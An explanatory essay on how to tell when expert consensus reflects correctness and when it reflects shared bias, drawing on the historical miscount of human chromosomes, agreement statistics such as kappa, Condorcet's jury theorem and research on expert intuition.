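# When expert agreement indicates correctness and when it reflects shared bias

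## What agreement, consistency and accuracy mean

People who cannot judge a technical question themselves usually ask experts, and they take agreement among the experts as a sign that the answer is right. Patients ask for a second opinion, courts hear from more than one examiner, and textbooks print what most specialists accept. But experts who had the same training, read the same literature and use the same instruments can also make the same mistake, and to an outsider their agreement looks much the same as if they were right. Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers have studied how to tell correct agreement from shared error.

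The number of human chromosomes, the threadlike bodies that carry a cell's genes, is a well-documented example of experts agreeing on a wrong answer. Before 1923, guesses at the number in a human cell ranged from 8 to 64, according to the magazine Distillations. In the early 1920s the zoologist T. S. Painter argued for 48, mainly against a Belgian rival, Hans de Winiwarter. According to Martin and Lynch's *Counting Things and People* (2009), several independent confirmations followed, and 48 was the textbook number for decades. Leo Sachs counted 48 again in 1952 and attributed the result to correct technique. Four years later Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published the correct count, 46, and the field accepted it almost immediately.

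Tjio and Levan got better slides by growing lung cells from four human embryos, using the drug colchicine to accumulate dividing cells, and spreading the chromosomes with a brief bath in dilute solution. In *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956), they report 46 chromosomes in 261 of the 265 cells they counted. They also mention a team that had repeatedly counted 46 in embryonic liver cells but stopped its study because it could not find all 48. When they re-examined earlier workers' published photographs, many seemed to them to fit 46 better than 48.

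Competent people kept counting 48 human chromosomes when there are 46. Chromosomes overlap and their edges are hard to see, so the counter has to decide what counts as one. One of Painter's drawings showed fifty bodies, and he suggested that the knife had probably cut some chromosomes in two. Martin and Lynch argue that such judgements let counters arrive at the number they expect, 46 as easily as 48. Tjio and Levan, who correctly counted 46, made such judgements too. They set aside cells with low counts as damaged, and thought that stray chromosomes might explain the four doubtful counts of 47 or 48. Explaining away odd results therefore does not always mean that a count is wrong. In 1940 the agreement on 48 was good evidence of what the next trained observer would report, but much weaker evidence of the actual number of chromosomes.

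### The terms

Experts *agree* when they give the same or nearly the same judgement on the same case. A *consensus* is agreement among a large majority of the experts in a field, and *unanimity* is agreement among all of them. An expert shows *self-consistency* by giving the same judgement when the same case comes up again. *Accuracy* is how close a judgement is to the truth, as shown by something other than expert opinion.

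To measure accuracy, a researcher needs an *answer key*, a set of correct answers established independently of the experts being tested. Biopsy results can serve as a key for radiologists' readings, and rain gauge measurements for weather forecasts, but the cytologists of 1940 had no answer key.

Errors come in two forms. A *shared bias* is an error that most or all of the experts make in the same direction, such as counting 48 human chromosomes instead of 46. *Noise* is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, either between experts or by one expert on different days.

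Whether experts can be accurate depends partly on the cues available to them. A *valid cue* is an observable sign that is related to the outcome. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment on skin disease in which some physicians saw a photograph, some read a list of every sign visible in it, and some read the list and then saw the photograph. All the listed signs were present, but only some were valid cues for the diagnosis. Trainee doctors diagnosed better when they had the list first. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with it, presumably because they already had a routine for picking out the signs that mattered.

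*Feedback* is information that reaches experts about whether their earlier judgements were right. The chromosome counters got very little. Martin and Lynch note that 48 was accurate enough for cataloguing species, and that the count came under serious scrutiny only in the 1950s, when researchers began trying to use chromosomes to diagnose disease.

The word "expert" can obscure the difference between reputation and accuracy. Larrick and Feiler reserve it for people whose knowledge leads to superior performance that they can reproduce. Other researchers identify experts by their credentials or by asking their peers. Larrick and Feiler object that an astrologer may reason from the stars to human behaviour with perfect consistency, and even eloquence, yet make predictions that don't match what happens. Astrologers from the same school might well agree with one another despite this inaccuracy.

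### Bias and noise in one equation

When several experts estimate a quantity whose true value is known, each expert's error is the estimate minus the true value. The usual summary of these errors is the *mean squared error*, which is the average of the squared errors. Squaring stops overestimates and underestimates from cancelling and gives large errors more weight.

Each error has two parts. One is the distance from the truth to the panel's average estimate, which is the same for everybody and is the panel's bias. The other is the distance from the panel's average to the individual estimate. Squaring the sum of the two parts produces a cross term, but the individual distances from an average always add up to zero, so the cross term vanishes over the whole panel. What remains is

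mean squared error = bias² + variance

where the variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman, a psychologist who spent most of his career on bias, gives the same equation as bias squared plus noise squared, noise being the square root of the variance. He calls it "completely trivial" and also extremely important, since it puts noise on the same footing as bias.

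Take a true value of 100 and two panels of three experts.

| | Estimates | Bias | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 119, 120, 121 | 20 | 400 | 0.7 | about 401 |
| Panel B | 85, 100, 115 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Panel A's members agree almost perfectly, but the panel is much worse than Panel B. Panel B's highest and lowest estimates are 30 points apart, yet its average is exactly right. Someone who saw only the six estimates, and not the true value, could calculate the two variances but nothing else in the last four columns, and would probably trust Panel A.

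If panel A kept its tight spread and its bias fell below about 12, it would have the smaller mean squared error, so disagreement is not an advantage in itself. Tight agreement means that the variance is small but leaves the bias unknown.

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the point with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. Each team of five shares one rifle, and each member fires one shot. One team's shots all land close together, away from the bull's-eye. The cluster is a good guide to where a sixth shot would land, as the agreement on 48 was to the next count, and it suggests that the shots have a common cause.

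### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of cases on which two experts give the same answer. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio's survey of such measures, gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They label the same 20 as statements and the same 50 as requests, so they agree on 70%.

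Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Two people who labelled utterances at random, using two labels equally often, would agree half the time, and they would agree more often if both used one label much more than the other. If 95% of the utterances were statements and each person applied the labels at random in that proportion, they would agree on 90.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 plus 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

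*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance that the two people achieved and divides it by the most they could have achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each person used each category. In the example, one person called 30% of the utterances statements and the other 40%, so by chance they would both say "statement" 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4) and both say "request" 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). Chance agreement is therefore 54%. With observed agreement of 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

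Correcting for chance can greatly change how strong agreement appears. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which pairs of expert scientists judged whether individual comments in reviews of scientific papers were correct. The pairs agreed on 84.7% of 568 comments by human reviewers, with a kappa of only 0.12, and on 87.6% of 340 comments by AI reviewers, with a kappa of 0.47. The low kappa for the human comments implies a chance agreement of about 83%, which is what one would expect if each judge called roughly nine in ten comments correct. Yet Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, was 0.81 for the same comments.

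So kappa needs careful interpretation even as a measure of agreement. Agreement between judges with chance agreement removed is usually called *interrater reliability*. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* notes that specialists still dispute which index measures it best. In *A signal detection framework for interpreting behavioral similarity*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) modelled two observers making yes-or-no choices. They found that kappa depends on how similar the observers are, how accurate each one is, where each draws the line between yes and no, and how common each category is. When the right answers are available, they instead recommend measuring the correlation between the internal evidence on which the two observers base their choices.

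For judgements on a numerical scale, researchers often report a *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It is a loose test of agreement. If the true values of three cases are 80, 100 and 120, and two experts both answer 100, 120 and 140, their correlation is 1 but every answer is 20 too high. A third expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 also has a correlation of 1 with them, despite giving a different answer in every case.

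None of these measures uses the right answer in its formula. Artstein and Poesio warn that good agreement cannot ensure validity, because two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. In their example, the two sorters agree on 70 utterances and split on 30. With only two categories, exactly one sorter is right on each of the 30. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 15%, if they are wrong on all 70 where they agree, to 85%, if they are right on all 70. By the same arithmetic, the scientists who judged the human review comments could have averaged 92% correct even though their kappa was 0.12.

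Two people who give different answers to the same question cannot both be right. Their average accuracy must therefore be below 100%, although one of them may still be right every time.

### The ceiling that inconsistency sets

Psychologists who design tests have an exact version of this limit. They call a measurement's consistency its *reliability*. *Validity* has a broader meaning, but here it means the correlation between the measurement and the outcome of interest.

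Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology, treats each observed judgement X as a sum, X = T + E. T is the average that the same procedure would give if somebody could repeat it endlessly on the same case. E is random error, which averages zero and has no relation to T or to the outcome. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. Since E has no relation to the outcome, any success in predicting the outcome must come through T, and the algebra gives

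validity = (correlation of T with the outcome) × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability, a bound that the teaching text *Validity and Reliability* also gives. If a doctor's repeated ratings of the same scans have a reliability of 0.49, their correlation with the patients' outcomes cannot exceed 0.70. If the reliability is 0.81, the limit is 0.90. This is one reason for noise audits, in which an organisation has several of its professionals judge the same cases and measures how much their judgments vary.

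High reliability allows high validity but doesn't guarantee it. The consistent astrologer may have a reliability of 1, which puts the upper limit on validity at 1, but the other factor in the equation is zero, so the validity is also zero.

Test theorists call T the "true score", though it need not be true. Petersen (2024), in *Reliability*, points out that the theory counts only random error as error, so the true score can include systematic error. If every cytologist adds the same two chromosomes to every count, the extra two become part of T and reliability does not fall. A high validity coefficient would not rule out such a mistake either, because an expert's estimates can be 20 too high in every case and still correlate perfectly with the truth. Accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, is therefore the stricter standard.

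### Four views of what agreement shows

Writers on expert judgement accept most of this arithmetic but differ on what to conclude when experts agree. Some hold that agreement is evidence of correctness, because people who err independently rarely give the same wrong answer. On this view, the strength of the evidence depends on error correlation, the degree to which experts err on the same cases and in the same direction. Others give weight only to a record of judgements checked against outcomes. A third group gives more weight to whether each expert would give the same judgement on the same case again than to whether experts agree with each other. Still others hold that the value of agreement as evidence depends on what caused it.

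## The view that agreement is evidence because independent errors rarely coincide

Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. Experts tend to reach the right one, and those who make mistakes tend to give different wrong answers. So if several experts give the same answer without copying it from one another, the simplest explanation is that it is right. Outsiders can use this argument without knowing anything about the subject. A patient, for example, can count how many doctors agree on a diagnosis without following their reasoning.

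*Trusting Expert Consensus*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, takes a strong form of this view, arguing that an overwhelming expert consensus should almost always outweigh any other evidence a non-expert might have, but that a bare majority is much weaker evidence. The essayist, who trained in philosophy, thinks most philosophers lack very good reasons for their opinions. A 2009 survey asked professional philosophers about 30 disputed questions and found no majority view on most of them. He concludes that experts who are deeply confused about their subject mostly fail to converge, so an outsider can detect the confusion by checking how much the experts agree. He would discount opinions that anyone could have predicted from facts irrelevant to the truth. For instance, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but most of them were religious before they took up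 philosophy.

He also asks for counterexamples, and the mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes is a fair candidate. The informal argument omits the assumptions that determine how rare such cases should be.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a theorem about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote, as a jury does between guilty and innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two assumptions. The first, independence, is that whether one member is right has no bearing on how likely another is to be right. The second, competence, is that every member has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is greater than one half. If both hold, the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches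 certainty.

Take eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time. A correct majority needs at least six right answers. The chance that exactly k of the eleven are right is

C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11 − k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k experts out of eleven. Adding this up for every k from 6 to 11 gives about 92%. If each expert is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives about 25%.

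| Each expert is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 70% of the time | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Below one half, a bigger panel is a worse one, and a majority of 101 such experts is almost always wrong.

The requirement that the experts be equally good matters too. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time. A patient who knew which of the three was best would do better to follow that expert alone.

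### What three matching opinions are worth

Condorcet's theorem gives the success rate of majorities in general. To work out how likely a particular answer is to be right once three opinions have matched, one needs Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Suppose that the question is yes or no, that the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and that each expert is right 70% of the time whichever answer is true. All three say yes. If the true answer is yes, the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. If the true answer is no, all three must have erred, and the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The probability that they are right is therefore

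0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.93

When three moderately accurate experts agree on a yes-or-no question, their shared answer can be as reliable as that of one excellent expert, provided their errors are independent. But if each expert were right only 40% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the shared answer would have only a 23% chance of being correct, and a patient consulting them should believe the opposite.

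The starting odds also matter. If the three experts diagnose a disease that only one patient in a hundred has, the same calculation gives the diagnosis a probability of about 11%, because their agreement multiplies starting odds of 1 to 99 by almost 13.

The argument is much stronger when there are more than two possible answers, because experts who err independently may choose different wrong answers. If there are ten equally likely answers and an expert who errs is equally likely to pick any of the nine wrong ones, three experts who are each right 70% of the time will be right 99.9% of the time when they agree. Even if each is right only 40% of the time, they will be right 96% of the time when they agree. With many options, agreement favors the right answer as long as each expert is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one.

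That result depends on the wrong answers being equally attractive. The chromosome counters could have reached many wrong numbers, but they kept finding 48. When most errors fall on one wrong answer, the question is effectively a choice between two answers, and accuracy above one half matters again.

### Using agreement to find the accurate experts

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) showed in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* that agreement can also help the patient with three unequal doctors decide which one to follow, even when nobody has a record of the doctors' past performance.

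Take two experts, i and j, who answer a long series of yes-or-no questions correctly with probabilities pi and pj. Compare each of them with the same third person, who is right with probability p. Expert i gives the same answer as that person when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the expected share of matching answers, which Kurvers and colleagues call *decision similarity*, is

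similarity of i = pi × p + (1 − pi) × (1 − p)

Expert j's similarity has the same form. Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms leaves

similarity of j − similarity of i = (pj − pi) × (2p − 1)

If p is above one half, the second bracket is positive and the more accurate expert agrees with the third person more often. For example, if j is right 90% of the time, i 60% and the third person 80%, then j matches the third person on 74% of the questions and i on 56%. The gap of 18 points is 0.3 × 0.6. If p is exactly one half, the gap is zero. If p is below one half, the less accurate expert agrees more often and so looks better. When the third person is right 40% of the time, j matches on 42% of the questions and i on 48%.

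An outsider can't be sure that any one person is right more than half the time. Kurvers and colleagues therefore compare each expert with everyone else in the pool and average the results. The condition is then that the others' average accuracy exceeds one half.

They tested the idea on four published data sets with answer keys. For each set, they ranked people by accuracy and by average similarity to the rest, then calculated the *rank correlation* between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

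| Judgement | People | Cases | Judgements | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a woman after a mammogram? | 101 radiologists | 155 | 15,655 | 0.56 |
| Is a skin lesion a melanoma? | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 4,320 | 0.83 |
| Will a geopolitical event happen? | 90 forecasters | 94 | 8,460 | 0.84 |
| Which of two US cities is larger? | 99 volunteers | 1,000 | 99,000 | 0.84 |

Only the two medical groups consisted wholly of experts. The forecasters were a mix of laypeople and specialists, and the people who judged cities came from a university's research participant pool. The radiologists, whose work most resembles the case of the patient with three doctors, had the weakest of the four correlations, though 0.56 is still substantial.

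The data also fit the idea behind this view, since accurate people made similar decisions, while inaccurate people differed from them and from each other. Kurvers and colleagues found that 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify the better performers. Groups of three whose members agreed more also made better majority decisions, contrary to the common advice to combine people who think differently.

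Real experts' errors are correlated, moderately so in the four datasets. Kurvers and colleagues simulated correlated errors by having nine people follow a tenth, an opinion leader, to varying degrees. As long as average accuracy was above one half, similarity was still positively correlated with accuracy in nearly every condition, though the correlation weakened as people followed the leader more.

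The simulations spread the copying evenly over the pool, and Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when some subgroups are more correlated than others. For example, a pool might contain six experts of one school who always give identical answers and are right 60% of the time, and four independent experts who are each right 80% of the time. On average, a member of the school would agree with the other nine on 80% of cases, and an independent expert on 60%. Choosing by similarity would therefore select a member of the school, even though the pool's average accuracy is 68%. Kurvers and colleagues saw no sign of such subgroups in their data.

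### From convergence to competence

If an outsider knows nothing about the experts, their agreement may be evidence of the panel's ability as well as of the correct answer. When each expert is known to be right 70% of the time, only the margin of a vote matters. Each dissenter cancels one supporter, so a vote of 7 to 4 is as strong evidence as a vote of 3 to 0. But if the experts share an unknown accuracy that is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, a vote of 3 to 0 makes the answer 94% likely and a vote of 7 to 4 only 81%, because such a divided vote suggests that the experts are not very accurate.

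Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, examined this inference with simulations. In one set, simulated people estimated a number between 1,000 and 2,000. Their estimates scattered around the true value, more widely for less competent people. In the other set, people chose among three options, with accuracy ranging from chance to perfect. The simulations used groups of 3 to 100 people and six mixes of good and bad judges.

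In every mix, answers that converged more were closer to the truth, and this relation was very strong. They also came from more competent people, but that relation ranged from very weak to very strong depending on the mix. When everyone is about equally competent, being in the minority is mostly bad luck.

These results hold for people who are unbiased and independent, because Pfänder and colleagues built the simulations that way. Every simulated person's estimates centred on the true value, and nobody who chose among options did worse than chance. Competent people of this kind would hardly ever give answers like the panel's 119, 120 and 121 when the truth was 100. The simulations show that convergence is a good sign if there is no shared bias, but they can't show how often that is the case.

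Pfänder and colleagues then ran six experiments, with 1,197 participants in the United Kingdom, to test whether ordinary people reason this way. In the first, 200 participants saw the estimates of three or ten players in an unspecified game and knew nothing about the players' skill. Participants rated their confidence in their own guess at 4.6 on a seven-point scale when the estimates were close together and 3.2 when they were spread out. They rated the players' competence at 4.8 and 3.5 respectively. In the fourth experiment, players chose among three options instead of giving estimates, and participants again trusted a player more when others had chosen the same option.

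The third experiment introduced a bias. Participants read three experts' predictions of a share price. Some participants learned that the experts had no stake in the price, and others learned that all three owned the share and would gain if people believed in a particular price. Close agreement raised the rating of the experts' accuracy by 1.9 points when they had no stake and by 0.9 when they did. The difference was in the same direction but smaller in the fifth experiment, which used financial advisers who had all invested in the same option.

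Agreement still had about half its usual effect on people's judgments when a shared motive could explain it. Three experts who all profit from the same number would give that number whether or not it was right, and Pfänder and colleagues say that convergence provides little evidence in that situation.

In the second experiment, participants trusted converging estimates slightly more when the players had talked at length beforehand, although Pfänder and colleagues had predicted the opposite. That need not be a mistake, since discussion often improves a group's estimates. In the sixth, participants gave agreement on one of ten options about the same weight as agreement on one of three, although by the arithmetic above it deserves more. The experiments are evidence about how readily people infer accuracy from agreement, but the estimates did not come from real players or experts, so their accuracy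 could not be checked.

### Whether the experts are mostly right

All these results for yes-or-no questions assume that experts are right more often than wrong, which is generally plausible. To do worse than chance across a whole field, a group would have to read its cues systematically backwards. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues call such fields unrealistic in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (2022). In all four 2019 datasets, average accuracy was well above chance.

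But a pattern that holds on average may not hold for the case at hand. Researchers in this area call a case *kind* if most people judge it correctly and *wicked* if most people get it wrong. When Kurvers and colleagues analyzed the two separately, people whose judgments were more similar to others' tended to be more accurate on kind cases but not on wicked ones, where anyone who sides with the majority is wrong by definition. Their method therefore identifies people who do well overall, but not those who solve the cases most people get wrong.

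Experts also don't seem to notice when a case is wicked. Litvinova and colleagues analysed data from 102 radiologists who had read some of the same mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The more the radiologists agreed on a case, the more confident each of them was and the less likely to change the reading later, whether the majority was right or wrong. All the repeated images came from women without cancer, so where the majority was wrong, most of the radiologists had independently raised the same false alarm. Results were similar for lower-spine X-rays that 13 practitioners read twice, though less conclusive for the wicked cases. Asking agreeing experts how sure they are therefore does little to reveal a shared mistake.

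A few wicked cases, in which the evidence misleads most experts, make agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time on five cases out of six, and 20% of the time on the sixth, which is wicked. Average accuracy is still 70%, as in the earlier examples, but three experts who agree are right 82% of the time instead of 93%, and eleven who agree are right only 83% of the time. If errors were independent and accuracy were 70% on every case, the odds that a unanimous eleven were right would be about 11,000 to 1. With the wicked cases included, the odds are about 5 to 1, and adding more experts can't raise them above that, because most experts are still wrong on one case in six.

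The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Condorcet's two assumptions, that experts are mostly right and that their errors are independent, are rarely justified together. If we group all cases together, it is plausible that experts are mostly right, but their errors are not independent because misleading evidence affects them all at once. If we consider only cases with the same evidence, it is plausible that the remaining errors are independent, but when that evidence is misleading, the experts are mostly wrong.

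Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe independence as "notoriously violated" and prove a weaker theorem with assumptions that are easier to defend. It requires only that evidence favouring the truth be more common than equally strong evidence against it. Larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones under this theorem, but no group's accuracy can exceed a fixed limit. That limit is the share of cases in which the evidence points towards the truth, excluding cases where it points neither way.

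This view is more modest than that of *Trusting Expert Consensus*, and more defensible. An outsider must still judge what kind of question the experts are answering. Kurvers and colleagues stress that their method needs no information about any individual, only whether people in the pool are right more often than not. A hospital choosing among new radiologists can learn that from studies of other radiologists whose patients were later followed up. Nobody could have learned it about the chromosome counters of 1940, because there was no confirmed count to check theirs against.

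## The view that only a record against outcomes counts

Kurvers and colleagues' method works only if the experts in the pool are right more often than not. Some writers treat whether experts meet that condition as the main question. On the strictest version of this view, experts' opinions deserve weight only if their earlier judgements proved accurate when checked against outcomes, so the number of experts who agree matters little.

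Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give the best-known argument for a version of this view. They ask when to trust a professional's intuition, meaning a judgement that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. Their test is whether the expert has worked in conditions that would let anyone build up a good record, though they don't require a full record for every expert.

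### Two research traditions

Gary Klein works in a tradition called naturalistic decision making, whose researchers study experienced people at work and mostly admire them. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting companies make decisions under time pressure. They expected the commanders to compare two options, but most thought of only one, which fitted a pattern they knew. The commanders imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it only if they foresaw a problem. Other researchers interviewed nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. When asked about particular cases, they described the cues they had used, some of which were new to the medical literature.

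Daniel Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, studies the errors caused by mental shortcuts. It goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies comparing human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and reoffending more accurately in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the judges had. Kahneman read the book in 1955 while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he got to know the candidates and could predict how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he remained just as sure about individual candidates. He called this feeling the illusion of validity.

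The two traditions also identify experts differently. Klein's colleagues usually ask peers who the experts are, and look for some evidence that those reputations reflect results. Kahneman's colleagues compare the expert with the best available formula. An experienced clinician who predicts better than a novice but worse than the formula may pass the first test and fail the second. Peers can therefore identify the best people in a profession without showing whether those people are accurate.

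With these backgrounds, Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree often. After several years of discussion, they found that they agreed on most issues and that their sharpest differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident pseudo-experts exposed, while Klein enjoys stories of bureaucratic procedures that fail. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already attributed the conflict between admirers and sceptics to the kinds of experts they studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied those in static subjects such as physics.

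### Valid cues and practice with feedback

Kahneman and Klein adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. A nurse sees that a baby is ill in the same way that someone notices that a friend looks tired. It follows that the environment must contain valid cues, and that the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

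The first condition depends on the world, not the expert. A burning building about to collapse very probably shows early signs, but a share price about to rise probably doesn't, because traders would already have acted on any public sign and moved the price. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class as share prices. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task. They argue that if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody could say how.

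Larrick and Feiler compare this limit to the one that reliability sets on validity. However talented the judges are, they cannot in the long run do better than the available cues allow, and there are no cues for predicting the toss of a fair coin.

An environment can be valid even when its outcomes are uncertain. Skilled poker and bridge players recognise favourable bets, but any single bet may lose, so a short record might not show their skill. For example, a player with a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and more than a 99.9% chance after 1,000.

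A short record can also make luck look like skill. If 1,000 people guess at random each year whether the stock market will rise or fall, on average about one will be right ten years in a row. Larrick and Feiler cite a study that found that economists whose extreme predictions had come true did much worse in later predictions. Anyone who relies on a record therefore needs a long one that includes the failures.

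Experts can't always learn whether their judgments were right. A weather forecaster finds out within a day whether it rained, and can check forecasts this way for years, but a clinical psychologist may never find out for certain whether a patient had the condition diagnosed. A manager sees how the people she hired performed but not how the rejected applicants would have performed, so she can't tell whether her criteria separate good candidates from bad ones. In other jobs the feedback is misleading because the expert's own actions help bring about the predicted result.

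Even good feedback doesn't improve people's judgment if they ignore it. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes a study of blackjack dealers who saw thousands of hands a week but judged how often certain hands occur no better than laypeople did. The researchers thought the dealers had no motive to pay attention.

Kahneman and Klein expect people with enough talent to become skilled eventually if they have strong cues and good feedback. They apply this view to studies comparing experts with formulas. In a review of 136 such studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, the formulas did better in 63, the experts did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. According to Kahneman and Klein, this research has not shown clinicians missing a highly valid cue that a formula used. They attribute the formulas' advantage to detecting weak cues and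 applying them every time.

The two conditions clearly separate firefighting from stock picking, but much professional work falls between the two. Kahneman and Klein give no numerical threshold for how valid the cues must be, and they disagree about the intermediate cases. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that major business decisions have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, even though the environment is not highly valid. Kahneman was warier, especially about nearly unique problems.

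### Why confidence does not show accuracy

Kahneman and Klein advise against relying on how sure experts say they are instead of examining the environment. Skilled and unskilled intuitions both draw on memory, and both usually come to mind as a single answer, without effort, so the expert cannot tell from the experience which kind it is.

They illustrate the problem with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents. About half the students at leading American universities get it wrong, and about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Intelligent people can thus agree on a wrong answer without copying one another, because the same answer occurs to all of them and few check it.

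Confidence tends to reflect how well the information fits together rather than how good it is. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat each other seem consistent, so people who rely on them feel surer than they should. Knowing the subject does not prevent this overconfidence. In a study that Larrick and Feiler describe, information technology experts and undergraduates answered questions about technology by giving ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. The experts' estimates were more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, and in both groups fewer than half the ranges contained the true figure.

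Still, Larrick and Feiler note that the most confident expert tends to perform better than the others, though by much less than the confidence suggests. Klein observed that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually decline to give opinions outside their field. They seem to have learned where their competence ends from clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. So confidence is probably more informative in professions with good feedback, and an outsider has to know about that feedback before interpreting an expert's confidence.

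Confidence also adds little to agreement, as Litvinova and colleagues found with radiologists. A patient who hears the same diagnosis from three confident doctors should not count their confidence as separate evidence.

### Tasks that experts do well and badly

Shanteau proposed that competence depends on knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, cognitive skills, good decision strategies and a suitable task. He thought earlier research had neglected the task. His review found that livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, among others, performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. He then looked for features of the work that distinguished the two groups.

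| Goes with good performance | Goes with poor performance |
|---|---|
| The thing being judged stays the same | It changes |
| Decisions concern objects | Decisions concern behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| Outcomes are fairly predictable | Outcomes are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Each task is unique |
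| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem breaks down into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The table includes agreement about what the experts observe, but not about what they conclude from it. Two grain inspectors who can't agree on whether a sample is damp are unlikely to grade it consistently. But scouts who agree that a young player is fast may all be wrong about how much speed matters.

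The features tend to occur together, since tasks that repeat also tend to provide feedback, so comparing whole professions cannot show how much each feature contributes. Comparing the same people across different tasks gives stronger evidence that the task matters. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, studied forecasts of temperature and precipitation. The forecasts were highly accurate and the forecasters agreed closely. Differences between the tasks were much larger than differences between the forecasters, so what a forecast predicted was a better guide to how far to trust it than who made it.

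Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists, because they do some of their work well and some of it badly. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm in professional life. Auditors may be good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

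Financial analysts are an especially clear case. Larrick and Feiler explain that analysts can value a company's shares quite well by applying the market's current ratio of price to earnings, and tend to agree widely on the proper price. Changes in the price are close to random, so they have almost no basis for predicting them. Their agreement that a share is worth $50 therefore deserves some trust, but agreement among the same analysts that it would reach $60 by next year would deserve hardly any, even though their credentials and manner would be the same. Kahneman suspects that professionals carry over confidence from short-term judgements, where they get plenty of feedback, to long-term ones, where they get little.

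### Agreement on a worthless cue

Kahneman and Klein write mostly about individual experts, but their argument implies that people who learned the same cues will tend to agree whether or not the cues are valid. Baseball scouts, for example, had years of practice but gave too much weight to a player's appearance. Larrick and Feiler add that professional teams overvalued speed compared with power and patience at bat. Scouts usually judge players as teenagers, and years pass before anyone knows how good the players are. By then injuries and coaching have also affected the result.

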